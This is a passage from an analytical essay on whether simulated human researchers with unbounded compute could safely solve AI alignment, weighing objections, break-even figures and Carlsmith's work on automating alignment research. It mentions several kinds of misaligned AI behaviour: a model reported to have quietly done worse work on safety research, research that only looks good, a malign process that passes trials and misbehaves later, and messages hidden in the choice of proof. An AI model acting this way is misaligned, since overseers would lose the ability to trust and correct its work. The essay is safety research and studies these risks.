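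The strictest output rule would accept only answers that a small, well-understood program can check. For example, the researchers might have to prove a mathematical statement that the designers chose before the simulation started. If the proof is valid, the statement is true whoever wrote the proof. People outside should still avoid reading it, because a hostile author can hide a message in the choice of which valid proof to submit. A choice among a million valid proofs can carry about 20 bits. The checker could therefore delete the proof and report only that one exists.

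A hostile process could still withhold a proof, but it could not get a false statement past a checker that has no faults. The designers could therefore trust proven answers about whether a piece of software can crash or whether a theorem follows from its axioms. They couldn't use this method to get the right goal for an AI, because nobody has an exact statement of that goal to prove. Researchers might eventually find one, but the designers would have to decide for themselves whether to trust it, because a proof checker can't verify that the statement means what they hope.

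## Whether unbounded compute only moves the alignment problem inward

Many of these safeguards exist to stop the simulated researchers from building what the designers are afraid to build themselves. This suggests a more general objection to the whole idea:

1. The researchers must eventually build a powerful AI or specify its goal.
2. Doing that safely is the alignment problem.
3. The simulation gives the researchers no decisive advantage in solving it.
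4. The simulation therefore only moves the problem from our world into theirs.

A commenter in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's formalization raised a version of this objection, saying that people may as well work on the problem themselves as hope to hand it to imaginary copies of themselves on imaginary hardware. The commenter compared the plan to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon and having its inhabitants work on global warming. The plan would make sense only for a team with enormous computing power and almost no time left.

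The same critic's more detailed *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* divides the work into three steps. Neuroscientists work out how people actually make decisions, theorists improve that procedure by its own standards, and engineers build an AI that uses the result. The critic complained that Christiano had specified none of these steps, only a safe way to delegate them. Anyone who wanted an AI friendly to *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, would start by studying how the worm makes decisions, and the critic saw no fundamental difference in the human case. But people, unlike worms, can do research, and that difference matters here.

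One reply said that only the indirect approach had a viable line of attack so far, and invited the critic to produce a direct one. This turns the dispute into a comparison of the two approaches. Moving the alignment problem into the simulation can be worthwhile, but much depends on whether the simulation is a better place to work on it.

### What the researchers have to produce

The researchers may only have to judge an AI's behavior rather than design an AI, since in Christiano's version the outer AI already exists. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* points out that a process of reflection must meet a much higher standard to control the entire future than to work out the consequences of today's actions. To guide an AI's choices, the judge only needs to be as wise as the AI. Suppose a dam would ruin a river in forty years for reasons that only the judge can see. The judge's low rating can't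 influence the AI's decision to build the dam unless the AI can predict that rating.

Researchers can rate the small actions of a cautious outer AI more easily than they can write a goal for the rest of history, but only if the AI's actions stay small. QACI's single action may launch a more powerful AI, and to rate that action well, the researchers would have to know what the new AI will do with the world.

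The researchers might also improve themselves instead of building an AI. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggested that humanity could carefully keep becoming more capable, perhaps forever. Simulated people could do this faster than anyone else, since they have models of their own brains to work on. They would still need to know which changes preserve their values, which is close to the original alignment problem.

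The objection's claim that specifying a goal safely is the alignment problem combines two jobs, choosing a good goal and building an AI that really pursues it. The simulation moves the choice of goal inward, but the designers still have to build an outer AI that faithfully adopts the result. They have to do this in the real world, with real rivals, before the researchers can help them.

One participant in the 2012 discussion proposed an AI that would hand control to a given program after a set number of steps and leave everything else to the simulated team. The participant thought this was strictly easier than building a friendly AI directly, unless it required solving the whole problem anyway, which they considered probable because almost every plan does. Another participant found such an AI hard to define, let alone build. If the second participant was right, the objection understates the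 difficulty, because a large part of the problem stays outside the simulation. If the researchers decide to build an internal AI, they take on both jobs themselves.

### Whether the simulation is safe only in a safe world

Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar objection to using predictive models for research: "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe". Predicting the next few years is dangerous if unaligned AI is likely to appear in that time, and less necessary if it is unlikely. Without some remedy, the method would not lower the overall risk.

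This argument works because the same laboratories, under the same pressures, determine both what really happens and what the model predicts. The connection is weaker if the model predicts a world very unlike ours. A sealed simulation of one woman in a room contains no competing laboratories, so what happens there doesn't depend on whether ours are about to do something reckless. The argument applies more strongly to QACI, because its user spends the interval on Earth among those laboratories.

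But the problem is just as hard inside the room as outside it. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment is equally likely to be moderately hard or very hard, and that people outside would solve the moderate version 60% of the time and the very hard version 5% of the time. The table compares them with simulated researchers, first assuming that people outside fail mainly because they are rushed, then assuming that the very hard version is beyond human ability. It excludes failures of the outer AI.

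| | People outside | Researchers, if haste is the obstacle | Researchers, if the hard version is beyond people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Very hard | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Average | 32.5% | 75% | 47.5% |

In the last column, the simulation helps only in the world where people already had a better than even chance. So a weaker form of the remark applies to sealed simulations, to the extent that people would fail because the problem is too hard for them and not because they lack time. Carlsmith makes the related point that anyone who thinks no amount of research at the level of the best human experts could solve alignment has to explain why enhanced humans, such as emulated brains, would do better.

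Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts that can at least describe laboratories that cooperate more and test more than real ones do. A sealed simulation likewise has to give the researchers something they could not have had outside it.

### Better conditions inside

The simulated researchers have no rivals and no deadline. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, April 2025) lists several practical reasons why real alignment research could fail, including too little time, staff and computing power. These worry Carlsmith more directly than the research being too hard to automate or early AIs sabotaging it. The simulation removes most of these practical problems, although it can't provide new data about the outside world. A researcher who wants to know what people in Brazil think of a moral question has to work it out from whatever the designers gave her at the start.

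More time helps only if people use it to settle their disagreements, and they may not. In a note to the essay, Carlsmith worries that some people could stay wrong about alignment even with vastly more time, resources and coordination than we have in the real world. The note accompanies a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano, two honest human beings, without working out who was right. A sealed simulation could give people much longer than ten years, but philosophers have also had much longer and still disagree.

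The designers can also choose who takes part. Outside, the least worried people tend to move fastest, so a single careless group can undo everyone else's caution. If ten laboratories each have a 95% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all ten are is only about 60%. A simulation with one group needs only that group to be careful. (The advantage shrinks if the group later splits into ten factions that each have a terminal.)

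It is harder for the designers to tell whether the person they choose is capable enough. One participant in the 2012 discussion said that a village fool would fail, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would not. A later commenter on indirect normativity thought the designers must work out enough in advance for the participants to know certain critical considerations. That is a smaller task than solving alignment, but the designers need to recognise which considerations are critical, and they may learn of one only when it is too late to add it to the simulation.

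Finally, the researchers can leave the computing power unused. This point came up in an online discussion about whether to study alignment by first imagining unlimited computing power. A critic suggested that having so much computing power might make the problem harder, because an AI that looks very far ahead has to deal with an enormous number of branching futures, and nobody could define good values for all of them. A defender replied that people can always choose not to use it, so at worst it makes the problem no easier.

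The defender is right about one person who never changes her mind. If she uses the terminal only as a calculator, it has no downside for her. But she and everyone she brings in have to keep choosing restraint for as long as the project lasts.

Another participant in that discussion thought that unlimited computing power could lead people to ask the wrong questions. An agent like AIXI can use a single model of the world that describes every atom, so people who study it ask what happens to a goal about carbon if the true model doesn't include carbon as a basic ingredient. A real machine has to switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and its designers have to make sure that "carbon" means the same thing in all of them. The sealed researchers might similarly produce an elegant theory of unlimited machines but leave the outer AI, which runs on ordinary hardware, with a goal it can't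 apply.

The defender gave an example of idealised theory proving useful. In the 1970s, programmers wrote "expert systems" out of large collections of hand-made rules, until Judea Pearl and others developed a general theory of reasoning with probabilities. The critic answered that the theory had quickly replaced the rules in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks later replaced far more of them. The researchers could at least test each idea on the sort of machine that will have to use it, because a terminal that can run anything can also imitate a slow computer exactly.

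### Worse conditions inside

The same terminal makes brute force feasible, and the people outside can't correct a researcher's mistakes. Carlsmith argues that AI could do alignment research at the level of top experts well before the "hand-off", his word for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping automated research safe or good. People could let the work continue at full speed, read it as it appeared, and step in only when they noticed a problem.

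In a sealed simulation, the hand-off is complete before the research begins. The researchers can correct one another, but they may not notice a fault in the initial program. If the model of the founder's brain makes her slightly too trusting, all her copies are too, and they might regard a normal person as paranoid.

The project also gets only one final answer. According to Carlsmith, people can usually try again after failing to make AI more capable, but they may not be able to after relying on a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe. Outside the simulation, some alignment mistakes are recoverable and others may not be. For example, a company can withdraw a model that flatters its users, and researchers can learn from it. Suppose any proposed goal has a 20% chance of containing a serious error. If people could try it on a weak AI first and catch nine errors out of ten, the risk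 would fall to 2%. If the simulation's result takes effect permanently, the risk stays at 20% unless the researchers inside the simulation do equivalent testing.

They could do a lot of this testing, since they can simulate weak AIs and whole populations of users. But they would be testing the goal in a world they built, so if they have misunderstood how real people will respond to the AI, their simulated users will probably reflect the same misunderstanding.

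Christiano later proposed having real people deliberate instead of hypothetical ones. Protected by their AI, they would have the space and security to think for as long as they wanted, and their eventual judgement of what the AI did would determine its utility. Christiano expected this to be safer and easier to implement, because an AI might be unable to reason well about the abstract definition of 2012, and people in a strange hypothetical situation might reach bad conclusions. Ideally, nobody in the new process would be able to tell that they were helping to define the AI's goal.

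The change makes some errors easier to correct but creates a new problem. People in a possible future might grow wiser and realise that the AI made a mistake in their past. If they report it, the AI will steer towards another future and they will never exist, so they have a motive to say they are satisfied. Christiano was not sure how to handle this, and expected many other ways of defining an AI's values to have the same problem in a worse form.

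### A break-even test

The designers have to weigh all this against what they could do without a simulation. Let $f$ be the chance that the outer AI faithfully runs the simulation, or reasons about it correctly, and acts on the result. Let $s$ be the chance that the inside stays sound, so that the researchers finish and no malign process writes the output. Let $d$ be the chance that people solve alignment without the simulation in the time they have. The scheme helps only if

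$$f \times s > d.$$

Nobody has measured these chances, but invented figures can show how the test works. In one case, a laboratory expects a reckless competitor to launch a powerful AI within months. In another, a laboratory has decades because governments have agreed to wait.

| | Rushed laboratory | Patient laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Outer AI is faithful ($f$) | 50% | 80% |
| Inside stays sound ($s$) | 40% | 60% |
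| **Success with the simulation** | **20%** | **48%** |
| **Success without it ($d$)** | **10%** | **50%** |

The rushed laboratory doubles its chances by using the simulation. The patient one would do slightly better without it, even though its outer AI is more likely to be faithful and its researchers are more likely to stay sound. The simulation mainly provides time, and the patient laboratory already has plenty.

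The test is simpler if a direct solution needs the same two jobs, so that $d$ is the chance of getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal multiplied by the chance $g$ that the designers choose a good one. If getting the AI to pursue the goal is equally hard either way, that chance is $f$ on both sides and cancels out, leaving

$$s > g.$$

With the figures above, the rushed designers would choose a good goal 20% of the time, compared with 40% for their simulated researchers. The patient designers would choose one 62.5% of the time, compared with 60% for theirs. In this form, the test compares how likely each group is to get the goal right, and the difficulty of controlling the outer AI is no reason to prefer either plan.

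The two chances probably aren't equal in practice. A simulation has an exact mathematical definition, which may be easier to give to an AI than a phrase such as "be kind". But the AI has to guess the result of a computation it may never be able to run. Designers who work directly might also build an AI that accepts correction, so they wouldn't need to choose the right goal the first time.

The test also treats every success as equally good. An outer AI that turns the Earth into computing hardware might preserve people's values in a program but destroy the place where they live. If the designers think such an outcome is worth half as much as success outside, the rushed laboratory's 20% is worth only 10%, and it loses its advantage. This loss depends on the design. One participant in the 2012 discussion thought that if an AI with Christiano's goal could see that taking over the world would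 serve that goal, it could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that careful laboratories could waste their lead by investing heavily in predictive models and then finding that nobody knows how to use them safely. Designers who spend their last two years on a simulation would take a similar risk, because they would lower their chance of solving alignment directly before learning whether the simulation works.

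If preparation took no time or effort, the designers could keep the simulation as a backup. A rushed laboratory that tried the direct route first and turned to the simulation whenever that failed would succeed 28% of the time: 10% directly, plus a fifth of the remaining 90%. But it would have to recognise its failure before launching anything, because a team that wrongly believes it has solved alignment will never use the backup.

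Christiano originally presented the idea as nearly a backup plan. He reasoned that people under threat of catastrophe should concentrate on surviving and delegate the philosophy to someone with more time. The 2012 critic made one exception, for a team with no time left, which is much the same situation. The two disagreed mainly about how likely that situation was and how much effort it deserved beforehand.

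### When people can trust delegated research

The designers could also delegate the work to real AI systems that people supervise. Carlsmith calls the target an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning an AI that safely does every kind of thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet this description, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build. It may be much easier, because a weaker AI would be enough.

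There is a good reply to the charge that delegation only moves the problem, at least when the delegate is an AI. People don't have to settle every hard question about alignment to build an AI that can work on those questions, just as they don't have to do much physics to build an AI that does physics. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build such an AI mostly through research they can test by experiment.

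A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* was mildly worried about an unintentional shell game, in which it is never quite clear what alignment work people must finish before the AI takes over the rest. Carlsmith answered that the argument changes little if one assumes an AI good enough for a full hand-off. Designers of a sealed simulation could easily create the same confusion. They can leave almost any awkward question to the simulated researchers, and may not notice that some must be answered before those researchers can exist.

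Simulated people may have human values from the start, a clear advantage over an automated researcher, whose makers have to give it something like those values. Carlsmith mentions this advantage as an attraction of brain emulation. But the automated researcher is easier to supervise. Carlsmith divides the evidence available to supervisors into evidence about the work itself and evidence about the process that produced it. For example, a reader can judge a textbook on string theory by following its arguments or checking who wrote and reviewed it.

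How much weight a convincing output deserves depends on what could have produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective hears an alibi so detailed and consistent that the suspect could hardly have invented it. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the alibi would be very weak evidence, because a superintelligence could easily make it up. The same applies to the output of a sealed simulation. A brilliant and careful argument for a certain goal is encouraging if the researchers wrote it, but a malign process could write one too.

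The designers therefore have to rely mainly on evidence about the process that they collect before the simulation starts. They can study the researcher they intend to copy and examine the initial program. If they had enough computing power, they could also run a short trial on a question whose answer they know and the simulated researchers don't. Carlsmith suggests similar trials for AI. In his example, physicists who know little string theory use an AI to reproduce recent results that its makers kept out of its training data.

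Such trials share a weakness that one commenter described in tests of AIs that do research. An AI that passes the easy tests may have learned to do good research or just research that looks good to people, and the difference shows up only on problems too hard for people to check. Simulated humans have less reason to produce research that only looks good, but a malign process could pass every trial and misbehave only in the real run.

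Checking that a theory has no gaps is also hard. Another commenter observed that a person can usually confirm a gap that an AI points out, but nobody can confirm an AI's report that there are none. Carlsmith replied that, as long as the AI isn't deliberately holding back, this resembles the problem of getting good suggestions from AI in other sciences. But researchers in other sciences can usually wait for a later discovery to fill the gap, while the sealed researchers have to notice it themselves before they write their answer.

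Carlsmith concludes that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, and that it would be unwise to count on brain emulation or a long pause instead. The automated researchers that Chen, Wen and Kirchner have since described did the kind of work Carlsmith expected to be easiest to delegate. When GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research, OpenAI's staff could notice and switch to another model. If a simulated researcher's work got worse in her fortieth year, nobody outside could notice or replace her.
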